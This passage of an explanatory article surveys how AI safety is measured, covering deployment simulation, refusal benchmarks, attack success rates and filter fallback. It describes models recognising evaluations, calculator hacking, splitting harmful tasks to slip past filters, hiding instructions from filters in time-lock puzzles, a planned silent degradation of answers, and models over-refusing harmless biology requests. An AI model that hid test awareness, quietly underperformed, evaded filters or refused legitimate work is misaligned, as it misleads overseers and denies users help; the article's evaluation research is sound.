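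But Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI gives more weight to a different check, in which a judge saw a real record and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated record 42.6% of the time; perfect realism would give 50%. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol when tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test were excluded. Excluding those tasks reduces the problem, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that GPT-6 Astra already did this, and notes that OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in that model's November successor.

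### Rare harms, attackers and new uses

OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Rare failures are also the hardest to grade, because a few false alarms can outnumber the real cases.

Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample risky subjects more heavily and correct for it afterwards. Suppose one conversation in a thousand concerns weapons, and the model fails in one in a thousand of those. A random sample of a million conversations would contain about one such failure. If testers instead sampled 100,000 conversations about weapons, they would see about 100 failures. They could then multiply the failure rate in that sample by 1/1,000, the share of all conversations that concern weapons, to estimate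 the overall prevalence of one in a million. They would need to know beforehand which subjects are risky, and old conversations would still not reveal dangers that arise only from a new model's abilities.

Harm from malicious users is harder to measure, because the prevalence of a harm that only attackers seek depends on how many people try as well as on the model. If someone seeks such a harm in one turn in 100,000, a model that always complied would add one violation per 100,000 turns, compared with the 8.6 forecast for harassment. A low prevalence may therefore mean that the model resists attacks or that hardly anyone has tried.

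Attackers may also be missing from the sample. The ChatGPT data left out temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic, conversations with attached files, and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models. Somebody planning a crime has good reason to choose one of these. Even when an attacker's conversation is in the sample, the simulation replaces one answer and stops. The investigators from the Government Accountability Office succeeded by building on each answer for hours, which a replay does not allow. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments, but those forecasts were of average rates, not of what a persistent attacker could get.

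People also change what they ask when a model improves. Conversations recorded before the ChatGPT upgrade described in the previous section would have contained few of the questions about poisons and biological weapons that followed it. Rates can also shift without a new model. In Williams and colleagues' data, they typically varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although system prompt updates may explain some of the weekly variation. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations, which should keep up with gradual drift but can't cover uses that first become possible when a new model is released.

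### Can outsiders run the same test?

Outsiders cannot repeat OpenAI's simulation because the conversations are private. They have to trust the company's sampling, graders and account of the results. All the evidence so far on the method's accuracy comes from OpenAI's researchers studying its own models.

WildChat is a public substitute. It contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who agreed to have their chats published in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. Their predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better, they were right 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but a weak basis for choosing between two products.

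*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at a rate similar to that in real use, even though the conversations were two years older than the model. Forecasts for individual failures were much rougher, with 95% of the forecasts within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to work with tools. That isn't surprising, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

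Outside testers usually can't see a model's chain of thought either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misbehaviour by the model only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled, because the final answer often gives no sign of what the model was unsure about.

WildChat also allows comparisons between companies, which can't share their private data with one another. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four developers and had an OpenAI model check the answers for any misbehaviour. That grader might favour OpenAI's models. Switching to a different OpenAI grader barely changed the ranking, but both graders could share that bias.

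The ranking closely matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that uses invented conversations to look for serious misbehaviour. Both methods covered 11 models, and they put 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't know which is right. Ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency that also governs behaviour when the stakes are high. Or common faults, such as making things up, may drive Petri's overall scores as well, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about rare and serious failures.

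## The case that no list of failures can be complete

OpenAI's audit could have caught calculator hacking before anyone had named it, because ordinary requests set it off. But some researchers doubt that any method will find all the failures that matter. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi describe the set of harmful intentions as "unknowable in advance" in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), which would make any written policy or list of test cases incomplete. They expect benchmark results to overestimate safety, because real attackers can be more inventive than the people who write benchmarks.

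This expectation is reasonable for attackers but not for ordinary users. A benchmark can also make a model look far worse than most people will find it, as OpenAI's harassment figures showed. The wider argument rests on four claims, some much stronger than others.

### Requests combine without practical limit

Suppose a tester wants to cover 300 harmful topics, about as many as AIR-Bench has categories. A user could put each topic in 100 different ways, in 50 languages and in 20 contexts, such as a homework helper or a shop's customer service agent. That makes

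300 × 100 × 50 × 20 = 30 million

opening requests. If the user can follow each answer with any of ten kinds of message, the number of conversations with one to five user messages is

30 million × (1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000) ≈ 333 billion.

At 1,000 conversations per second, running each of them once would take more than ten years.

In *Security practices in AI development*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) compare the problem to software testing. A program that makes 30 yes-or-no decisions in a row can take about a billion different paths (2^30). Each further decision doubles that number, so running tests in parallel can't keep up for long.

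The count exaggerates the difficulty, though, because many of these conversations would give the tester the same information. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could estimate a model's full score on several benchmarks from about ten requests. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft's red team found something similar with languages. Microsoft did the later stages of training for its Phi-3.5 models only in English, yet the models' refusals carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. If every language behaved like that, the tester could divide the 333 billion by almost 50. The paper leaves open whether the pattern holds for languages with less training data.

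Testers can treat two kinds of request as one only after checking that models respond to both in the same way, and sometimes models don't. In Tech Against Terrorism's tests, calling a request "research" made models much more likely to comply. Microsoft's team tested a model that accepts images and text, and it usually refused harmful requests typed as text but often complied when the same words appeared in an image. A tester who combined many topics, wordings and languages but didn't think of images could have run billions of tests and missed this weakness. Overlooking a whole type of variation is therefore a more serious problem than having too many combinations to run.

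### New abilities bring harms that nobody has listed

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft tested more than 100 products between 2021 and 2024. They conclude that testers can't rely on safety benchmarks when a model gains a new ability, because benchmarks measure "preexisting notions of harm". Their example is persuasion. They got a model to play a scammer and connected it to software that converts speech to text and text to speech, so that it could hold a spoken conversation with a victim.

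This is a weaker example than it first appears, because lists of harms already include scams, but the older tests couldn't measure how well a model persuades someone in a live conversation. Calculator hacking fits the claim better, but it is a fairly mild fault. People can also be slow to add a known harm to a list. In January 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release, Microsoft's team was still working with psychologists and doctors on guidelines for testing how chatbots respond to people in distress.

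A new ability can also open another route to an old harm. A small model that can't read encoded text won't follow instructions written in it, but a larger model might. A prompt set that covers one model well can therefore have gaps when testers use it on the next.

This is a good reason to revise lists often, and Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend building new benchmarks from what red teams discover. Those benchmarks will still come after the discovery, and how much the delay matters depends on how many people encounter the harm in the meantime.

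### The same answer can help or harm

The harm a piece of information can do depends on who reads it and what they already have. For example, a warehouse's delivery times are useful to a driver, but also to a thief who already has the gate code.

Developers encounter this problem in real investigations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that a meaningful share of the threats the company finds involve "gray zone" requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be innocent or abusive. OpenAI banned a group of Korean-language accounts that it linked to malware development. Each account seemed to keep to one narrow job, such as adapting a browser extension or setting up a private network. To catch such groups, OpenAI looks for patterns in their behavior over time instead of judging each exchange by itself.

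Whether an output is harmful depends on the product as well as the person. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the same model could help someone write fiction or summarise patients' medical records. An invented detail is welcome in a short story, but in a medical summary it could lead a doctor to prescribe the wrong drug.

Testers can specify the reader, as *Safe for Whom?* does, but each type of reader they add multiplies the number of cases. In real use, a model often can't check what people say about themselves. Still, this objection applies only to answers that have a legitimate use. Almost anyone could grade complete instructions for a mass-casualty weapon without knowing who asked for them. The Artificial Analysis index largely avoids the problem by covering a narrow set of harms.

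### A harmful task can be split into harmless requests

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) describe in *LLM Censorship* how someone who knows the structure of a harmful task can request its parts in separate conversations. Each part may be acceptable on its own, so a filter that checks one answer at a time may block none of them. They credit Isaac Asimov with a fictional version, in which several robots forbidden to harm people each do something that seems innocent and together poison someone.

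A follow-up study measured how much an attacker learns from all the answers together. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, had one model put a series of harmless-looking questions to another. The attacking model gave its probability for the correct answer to a dangerous multiple-choice question before (*p*₀) and after (*p*₁) this exchange. The amount of information leaked is

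*p*₁ × ln(*p*₁ / *p*₀).

A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 scores 0.9 × ln 9 ≈ 1.98, while a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 scores only about 0.02. Both are ninefold increases, but after the second the attacker still has almost no idea of the answer.

With one attacking model, splitting leaked 0.95 on biology questions, compared with 0.43 for a standard jailbreak, and set off the safety filter about 0.3 times per attack, compared with 1.2. On chemistry questions, splitting had a clear advantage with another attacking model, but its advantage with the first model could have been chance.

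An attacker can also divide the work between models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, combined a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that often didn't. On a task that involved writing deliberately flawed code, one pair succeeded 43% of the time, while each model alone succeeded about 3% of the time or less. This was the largest gain they found. With the same partner, another weak model improved only from 25% to 31%. A developer who tests its own model in isolation can't detect any of these gains.

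Those models are now old, but *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5 answered about 1% of harmful questions asked directly and about 48% of the harmless-looking parts of such questions.

Outside the laboratory, attackers also split harmful tasks into harmless-looking requests. In OpenAI's 2025 cases, its models refused openly malicious requests, so people asked for innocuous pieces and probably assembled them elsewhere. In November 2025, Anthropic described a cyberattack whose operators gave Claude "small, seemingly innocent tasks" without revealing their purpose. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different companies' models at different stages of an operation.

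Splitting a task still requires the attacker to know what to ask for and how to put the pieces together, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 paper. In the extreme case, a model that will write each letter of the alphabet could supply every letter of a forbidden document, but the attacker would already need the document to put them in order. Splitting therefore helps people with some expertise more than novices. OpenAI also found no evidence that its models had given the attackers in its cyber cases new capabilities.

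This claim is a strong objection to scoring answers one at a time but a much weaker objection to uplift studies, which test people on the whole task.

Preventing the attack is harder than measuring it. Glukhov and colleagues (2024) prove that any safeguard that guarantees a limit on what attackers can infer also makes the model less useful to honest users, because attackers and honest users want some of the same information. One such safeguard would withhold answers at random, more often when an answer could reveal more.

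### A theorem about prompts

Several researchers have tried to prove that safeguards must fail. Their theorems are about training and filters, but they matter for testing too, because a filter that recognised every harmful answer could also grade test answers perfectly.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text,

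*P* = α*P*₋ + (1 − α)*P*₊,

where *P*₋ behaves badly, *P*₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad source before the user has written anything. A prompt shifts the weights. Text that is more typical of *P*₋ than of *P*₊ makes the model more likely to continue like *P*₋. With a suitable prompt, each sentence multiplies the odds of *P*₋ by roughly *e*^β or more, where β measures how different the two sources are.

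Suppose α is one in a million and β is 2. After seven such sentences, the odds of *P*₋ are about *e*^14 / 10^6, or 1.2 to 1. After ten, they are about 485 to 1. If training made α a million times smaller, the attacker would need only about seven more sentences. By the theorem, for any α above zero, some prompt makes the model's expected behaviour almost as bad as that of *P*₋, or worse. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting the length of prompts could help in theory, but with these numbers the limit would have to be too short for most ordinary work.

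Any model can be written as a mixture of this kind, but the other assumptions are stronger. The two sources must stay different however long the prompt gets, and *P*₋ must keep producing bad behaviour whatever the prompt contains. If training removed a behaviour completely, α would be zero and the theorem would not apply.

Wolf and colleagues tested their theory on Llama 2. They had no way to extract *P*₋ from it, so they trained another copy to behave badly and used its text as prompts. The original model's behaviour deteriorated within a few sentences, much as the theory predicts. But the behaviours they tested were disagreeableness and opposition to immigration, which require no specialist knowledge. The theorem also covers only the next sentence the model writes. Getting one hostile sentence from a model is far easier than getting several pages of accurate technical instructions.

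Bullwinkel and colleagues claim that a long enough prompt can elicit any output a model has some chance of producing. The theorem by Wolf and colleagues proves less than this, but it supports Bullwinkel and colleagues' practical conclusion that training makes jailbreaks harder without making them impossible.

### Theorems about filters

Glukhov and colleagues (2023) use Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Language models can write programs, so no filter could correctly sort every program they might write into harmful and harmless.

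The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it technically doesn't apply to real ones. Even under that assumption, a filter could approve the programs it can verify and block all the others. It would block many harmless programs but let no harmful ones through. The theorem rules out only a filter that makes neither kind of mistake. Spelda and Stritecky cite the result without mentioning these limits, though they add that trained classifiers can make jailbreaking harder in practice.

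Glukhov and colleagues also give a proof for answers of limited length. If a user can have the model write its answer in a secret code, any innocent-looking text might be a harmful one in disguise, so a filter would have to block everything to stop every harmful answer. The proof assumes that the model can apply any code accurately and that the filter checks only the output. Glukhov and colleagues say it doesn't apply to a system that also examines the user's input, as many products do. The proof also sets a very strict standard, because it counts a text as harmful if any reader might know how to decode it.

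Later work relies on cryptography instead. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. If an attacker hides a harmful instruction in such a puzzle, a model that runs for long enough can recover it, but a much faster filter can't detect it. This difference in computing power is realistic because companies usually want filters that cost much less to run than the model.

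Ball and colleagues built the model in their proof to solve the puzzle and follow the hidden instruction, and they accept that its behaviour may be contrived. Their theorem shows that such a model can exist, but does not show that any company's model behaves this way. They argue that flaws that once looked artificial have later caused real damage, such as in a 2016 attack on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, in which thieves took more than $60 million.

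They also prove that output filters can fail, even filters that run longer than the model does. The proof covers cases where judging an answer is very hard, such as a complex business plan with a hidden harmful effect. It has little bearing on answers that an expert would immediately recognise as dangerous.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't guarantee safety on their own. Their proofs support this if "guarantee" means protection that works for every possible model. Developers can't tell from the proofs whether a particular filter stops 50% or 99.99% of the attacks on a particular product, so they still have to test it.

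### The comparison with polls and drug trials

Defenders of finite tests can reply that other fields draw conclusions about huge populations from small samples. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen voters has a margin of error of about three percentage points, whether the country has one million voters or 300 million. A drug trial may test a few thousand patients to learn about millions. Similarly, 1,000 conversations drawn at random from the 333 billion in the counting example would give a reasonable estimate of the average failure rate across all of them.

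A random sample can estimate how often a model fails without a complete list of failures, but the sample must be drawn from a defined population. Pollsters can start from a list of voters, but nobody has an equivalent list of requests, and testers who weight requests differently get different results. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of requests in English and 20% of those in less common languages. If 90% of a tester's sample is in English, the expected failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. If half is in English, the rate is 10.5%. Both results can be correct because they describe different populations.

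Spelda and Stritecky argue that any prediction of reliability from a limited set of tests depends on an assumption about how errors are spread over the untested cases. A random sample removes the need for that assumption, but only within the population it was drawn from. For ordinary use, a company's own recent traffic is a fairly suitable population, and deployment simulation samples from it.

Attackers are a harder problem because, unlike an illness being treated with a drug, they search for cases where the safeguard will fail. Suppose one conversation in a million produces a dangerous answer. A random sample of 1,000 has about a 0.1% chance of including one, and most users will never see it. But someone who discovers how to trigger it can do so repeatedly and tell others. The failure rate could then be one in a million for the public and close to 100% for people who know the method.

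A larger random sample would measure the failure rate for the public more precisely but give almost no information about the rate for attackers. Testers have to search for the failures an attacker would find by working as an attacker would, including with automated methods that reward variety. Even a long search may miss one, so Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend a more modest aim, borrowed from computer security, of making an attack take more time, money and expertise than it is worth to the attacker. Testers can estimate how much an attack takes without a complete list of failures, by recording what each successful attack required.

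## Whether a refusal rate measures safety

A refusal rate measures safety only if models that refuse more are also less likely to do harm. Several teams tested parts of this assumption in 2026. Their results are strong evidence against using a single overall refusal rate to measure safety, but much weaker evidence against using refusal rates on carefully chosen requests.

### Refusing more and refusing the right things

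In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues sent the 141 biology requests in RefusalBench to 19 models, using the same short system prompt each time. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. Within the matched groups, the researchers compared how often models refused tasks involving a harmless human protein with how often they refused the "dual-use" versions of the same tasks, which involved a toxin or a tightly controlled organism.

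| Model | All requests refused | Harmless refused | Dual-use refused | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100.0% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100.0% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.00 |

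Kimi K2.6 refused the most requests but hardly distinguished between harmless and dual-use ones. Grok 4.20 came seventh by refusals and first by J.

Weidener and colleagues conclude that refusal rates misrank models, and their figures show this mainly for the models that refuse most. Across all 19 models, the Spearman correlation between the ranking by refusals and the ranking by J is about 0.78. Models that refuse almost nothing score badly on both measures. Among the seven models that refused most, however, the correlation is about −0.76, so the order is largely reversed. These seven already refused at least 82% of the dual-use requests, so any large increase in their refusals had to come mostly from other requests.

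A buyer can mistake a higher refusal rate for better safety. Claude Opus's overall refusal rate rose from 75.0% to 90.9% between versions 4.6 and 4.7, but both versions refused every dual-use request. Of the 23 requests that only the newer version usually refused, 21 were about harmless human proteins.

J has its own weakness, because it depends on which requests the tester thinks a model should refuse. The dual-use requests in RefusalBench have a legitimate research purpose. One asks for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin. Such a protein might be useful as an antidote, so a model that answers the request may be doing the right thing.

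Weidener and colleagues therefore wrote another 15 requests with an explicitly harmful aim and no medical or defensive purpose. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused these 96% of the time. Replacing the dual-use requests with them raises Gemini's J from 0.13 to 0.92 but lowers GPT-5.4 Mini's from 0.38 to 0.06. Part of that drop may be due to the grader, which checks for a list of refusal phrases, since GPT-5.4 Mini often deflected dual-use requests without openly declining.

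Weidener and colleagues' online leaderboard uses the explicitly harmful requests to calculate J, so Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks third there but eighth in the paper. The leaderboard's ranking suits a buyer who wants a model that recognises obvious danger. The paper's ranking is better for choosing a model that can tell similar research tasks apart, provided the buyer agrees that the dual-use ones should be refused.

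A refusal rate also depends on the tasks in the test. The four Anthropic models in the study refused 10.1% of requests to predict the structure of a harmless human protein and 83.6% of requests to design a harmless enzyme. A test with a larger share of enzyme design requests would have produced a higher over-refusal rate for the same models.

### Cautious answers that still help

DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro refused the dual-use requests at nearly the same rate (0% and 1.3% of trials), but they differed in how fully they complied. Nova Pro complied fully in 96.2% of trials, while DeepSeek R1 complied fully in 59.1% and partially in another 36.2%. A model complies partially when it does the task but leaves out important parts and adds warnings or qualifications. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did this in 64.3% of trials.

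Weidener and colleagues found this pattern in nine of the 18 frontier models. Each of the nine refused fewer than half of the dual-use requests and partially complied with at least 10%.

Whether the pattern is reassuring depends on what the models left out. Some of the answers may be good safe completions, and others may be complete procedures with a disclaimer attached. Weidener and colleagues have not yet graded the content, so the share of each is unknown. Only 32.4% of the 540 partial answers from these nine models gave a safety-related reason. In the rest, the model may have omitted something because it lacked the information or the skill.

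### Over-refusal as a guide to harmful answers

Al Hasan and Biswas audited 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between how often a model refuses harmless requests and how often it gives harmful answers (r = −0.032, p = 0.89). If frequent refusals were a general sign of safety, models that refuse more harmless requests should give fewer harmful answers. They concluded that over-refusal gives essentially no information about harmful compliance.

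That conclusion depends heavily on Airavata, which did badly on both measures. It refused 40.70% of the harmless requests, while no other model refused more than about 11%. Leaving it out changes the correlation to about −0.40. With 20 models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about 8% of the time, so the data are compatible with a moderate trade-off as well as with none. But a correlation of −0.40 explains only about 16% of the variation in harmful compliance (0.40²), so a model's over-refusal rate is a poor predictor of how often it complies with harmful requests.

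Airavata's result also depends on the prompt set. The 40.70% comes from OR-Bench, but the model refused only 1.56% of the harmless requests on XSTest.

The audit gives firmer evidence that a model can do well on both measures. Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.80% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench and complied harmfully with 0.16% of the toxic ones. A developer therefore can't excuse a high rate of over-refusal as an unavoidable consequence of safety, at least on requests like these.

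The correlation Al Hasan and Biswas report concerns refusals of harmless requests. Their paper opens by calling refusal rates a poor proxy for safety, but the correlation doesn't show that refusals of harmful requests are uninformative. A model that refuses a harmful request has not given a harmful answer to it, however it handles harmless ones.

Average rates can also hide differences between groups of people. On ToxiGen, a hate speech dataset, Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts mentioning Jewish people, almost twice its average of 8.61%. Airavata complied harmfully with 8.99% of toxic prompts about mental disability, compared with 4.22% for the whole set.

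### One score for several traits

A refusal rate on harmful requests could still mislead if it combined several unrelated tendencies. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in HarmBench, using results for 81 models from Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard. They analysed 398 of the 400 requests.

Their method, item response theory, is the one that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues borrowed from educational testing. If an exam measures only one ability, students who solve the hard questions should nearly always solve the easy ones. If some students do well in algebra and badly in geometry while others do the reverse, a single mark describes none of them well. The basic formula for the probability that a model passes a request, meaning that it answers safely, is

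*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where θ is the model's level of the trait, *b* is the difficulty of the request, and *a* is how sharply the request separates models with more of the trait from those with less. A model whose θ equals *b* has a 50% chance of passing. If *a* is 1 and θ is two units above *b*, the chance is 88%.

Stewart and colleagues fitted versions with different numbers of traits to 80% of the results and used them to predict the other 20%. The best version with one trait gave the actual results an average probability (geometric mean) of about 72%. A version with three traits reached about 77% and did better in all five random splits of the data. Its three traits correspond to direct requests, requests embedded in a longer text, and requests to reproduce copyrighted material.

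The copyright requests, a quarter of the set, seem to cause much of the problem. Scores for direct and embedded requests correlated at 0.785, while copyright scores correlated with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues suggest that a model's ability to reproduce a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorised the text in training, so a model can pass these requests without recognising any harm. When they removed the copyright requests, splitting the rest into two traits still improved the predictions, but only slightly.

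Two invented models show what the combined score can conceal.

| | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright requests passed (of 100) | 20% | 80% |
| Other requests passed (of 298) | 90% | 70% |
| Overall score | 72.4% | 72.5% |

Someone worried about weapons or cybercrime should clearly prefer G, but the overall scores are almost equal.

The combined score can also create misleading differences between companies. Stewart and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models matched by overall score still behaved differently on 13 requests, but on only one when matched separately for each type of request. They caution that the second method could also remove real differences between the companies.

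Besides HarmBench, HELM Safety tests refusals of harmful requests with SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful part of XSTest. These three sets are saturated, with average pass rates between 92% and 94%, so they can still expose an unusually weak model but do little to separate the others. HELM Safety averages five benchmarks, so a 20-point gap between two models on HarmBench shrinks to four points in the overall score if they tie on the other four.

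The average pass rate on HarmBench was 67%, although the Stanford AIMS Lab lists the benchmark as saturated. The scoring rule may explain part of this disagreement, since Stewart and colleagues counted an answer as a pass only if both graders gave it full marks. Under that rule, closed models averaged 77.6% and open-weight models 50.7%, so HarmBench still showed a difference between the two groups.

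### When attack success rates are comparable

Attack success rates avoid some of these problems because they count harmful answers directly. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that researchers can compare two of these rates only if both estimate the same quantity and measure it accurately.

Two success rates estimate different quantities if they allow different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to judging a new drug by survival after two years and an old one by survival after three. In an experiment with Llama 2, they sent 160 supposedly harmful requests without any jailbreak, 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers more random. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks, also with about 50 attempts, but only 31% for plain requests with a single attempt. The 83% and 88% aren't exactly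 comparable because the graders differed, but much of the jailbreak's apparent advantage probably came from the extra attempts.

The measurement is accurate only if the requests are really harmful. The same 160 requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one clearly violated OpenAI's policy. A model that sensibly answered the other nine would appear easy to attack, and its refusal rate would look too low.

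The grader must also make similar errors on both models. If it correctly flags a share *t* of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless ones, the expected measured rate is

*t*α + *f*(1 − α),

where α is the true rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems have the same true rate, 50%, and the grader is right about 80% of each system's answers. One system scores 46% and the other 60%. This happens, for instance, if *t* is 0.76 and *f* is 0.16 for the first system, but 0.90 and 0.30 for the other. Equal overall accuracy is therefore not enough for a fair comparison.

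Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming that only looks for examples of failure, so their conditions matter when someone converts attack results into a percentage and uses it to rank models.

### When a filter refuses or another model answers

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched on 9 June 2026, makes it harder to say what counts as a refusal. When a request to Fable 5 was blocked in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. Developers who connected to Fable 5 directly got a refusal unless they had set up this fallback themselves.

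Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that the service returned the label "refusal" both when a filter blocked a request and when the model itself declined. A separate field could name the filter, but it was sometimes empty. Testers who recorded only the label would have counted filter blocks and the model's own refusals together.

Testers also have to decide how to score the fallback. Suppose they send 100 harmful requests and the filter blocks 80, which go to the older model. The older model refuses 70 of these and gives harmful answers to 10. The new model receives the other 20, refuses 15 and gives harmful answers to 5.

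| What the tester counts | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Every block as a refusal | 95% |
| The final answer the user receives | 85% |
| Only requests that reached the new model | 75% |

The 85% best describes the user's experience. The 75% comes closest to describing the new model itself, but it covers only requests that got past the filter, and those requests may be unusual. The ten harmful answers from the older model may also be less serious. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the fallback model in use by August could not give a malicious user as much help with biology as Fable 5 could.

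On tests of ability, a model's score can depend heavily on how refusals are counted. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions when the testing firm Vals AI accepted fallback answers. Counting refusals as failures cut the score to 55.56% and moved the model from second place to 94th.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that after a switch to the fallback model, the service can send later messages straight to that model for about an hour. The answers to those messages contain no marker of a switch, so anyone testing long conversations has to check the service's records to see which model answered.

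A refusal rate for a filtered product also needs a date, because its filters can change. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June and restored it on 1 July. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new filter blocked, in over 99% of cases, the jailbreak that had prompted US export controls. At launch, Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology requests, including harmless ones, so that it could release the model sooner for other work. It loosened the biology filter in August.

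A model's refusal rate depends on the subject, even on a single date. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Yet Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying at launch that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. Most users would have seen few of the refusals Vals AI reported.

A refusal rate may miss some safeguards because they produce no refusal to count. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes a passage from the original system card on requests for help building frontier language models. Anthropic planned to make Fable 5 less effective on these requests without telling the user, for example by modifying the prompt. A grader would have recorded a weak answer as compliance. Anthropic's documentation now lists such requests among those that return a visible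 refusal.

Filters probably affected RefusalBench too. Weidener and colleagues' graders gave the same reason, safety policy, for 2,218 of the 2,223 refusals from Anthropic models, which suggests a standard block more than case-by-case judgment. When the researchers tried four other system prompts on a smaller set of requests, the refusal rates of two Anthropic models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points. The rates of three models from other companies varied by 26.7 to 86.7 points, mostly because one prompt included an instruction to refuse when in doubt. A company can therefore raise some models' refusal rates substantially with a few sentences of instructions.

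### Where refusal rates still work

Even if much of this criticism is valid, refusal rates are still useful for requests that have no legitimate use, because refusing those is right no matter who is asking. Weidener and colleagues' 15 explicitly harmful requests nearly fit this description, so a buyer can learn something important from the refusal rate alone. Seven models refused in all 75 trials, while Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only once.

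The buyer still needs a separate score for harmless requests, because one of the seven, Kimi K2.6, refused almost everything. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports high rates of harmless responses to harmful requests, and over-refusal rates among the lowest of any recent Claude model.

Reporting a separate score for each category would address most of the objection from the HarmBench audit. If Stanford published the copyright results separately, nobody would confuse models like G and H. But category scores are less precise because they are based on fewer requests, as with the small categories in AIR-Bench. HarmBench has only 25 requests about harassment, so a 67% pass rate on them has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

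Separate scores help less with dual-use requests, because people disagree about which ones a model should refuse. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that their automated test can't distinguish justified refusals from excessive ones in these cases, and that independent experts would have to judge each request. Without those judgments, we can't know whether a model that refuses every dual-use request is preventing serious harm or blocking legitimate work, such as developing an antidote.

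## Whether the graders can be trusted

Even when everyone agrees that a model should refuse a request, a grader has to read the answer and decide whether it is harmful. Language models now do much of this grading. Refusal rates, severity scores, attack results and forecasts for ordinary use all depend on these judgments.

### Agreement with people

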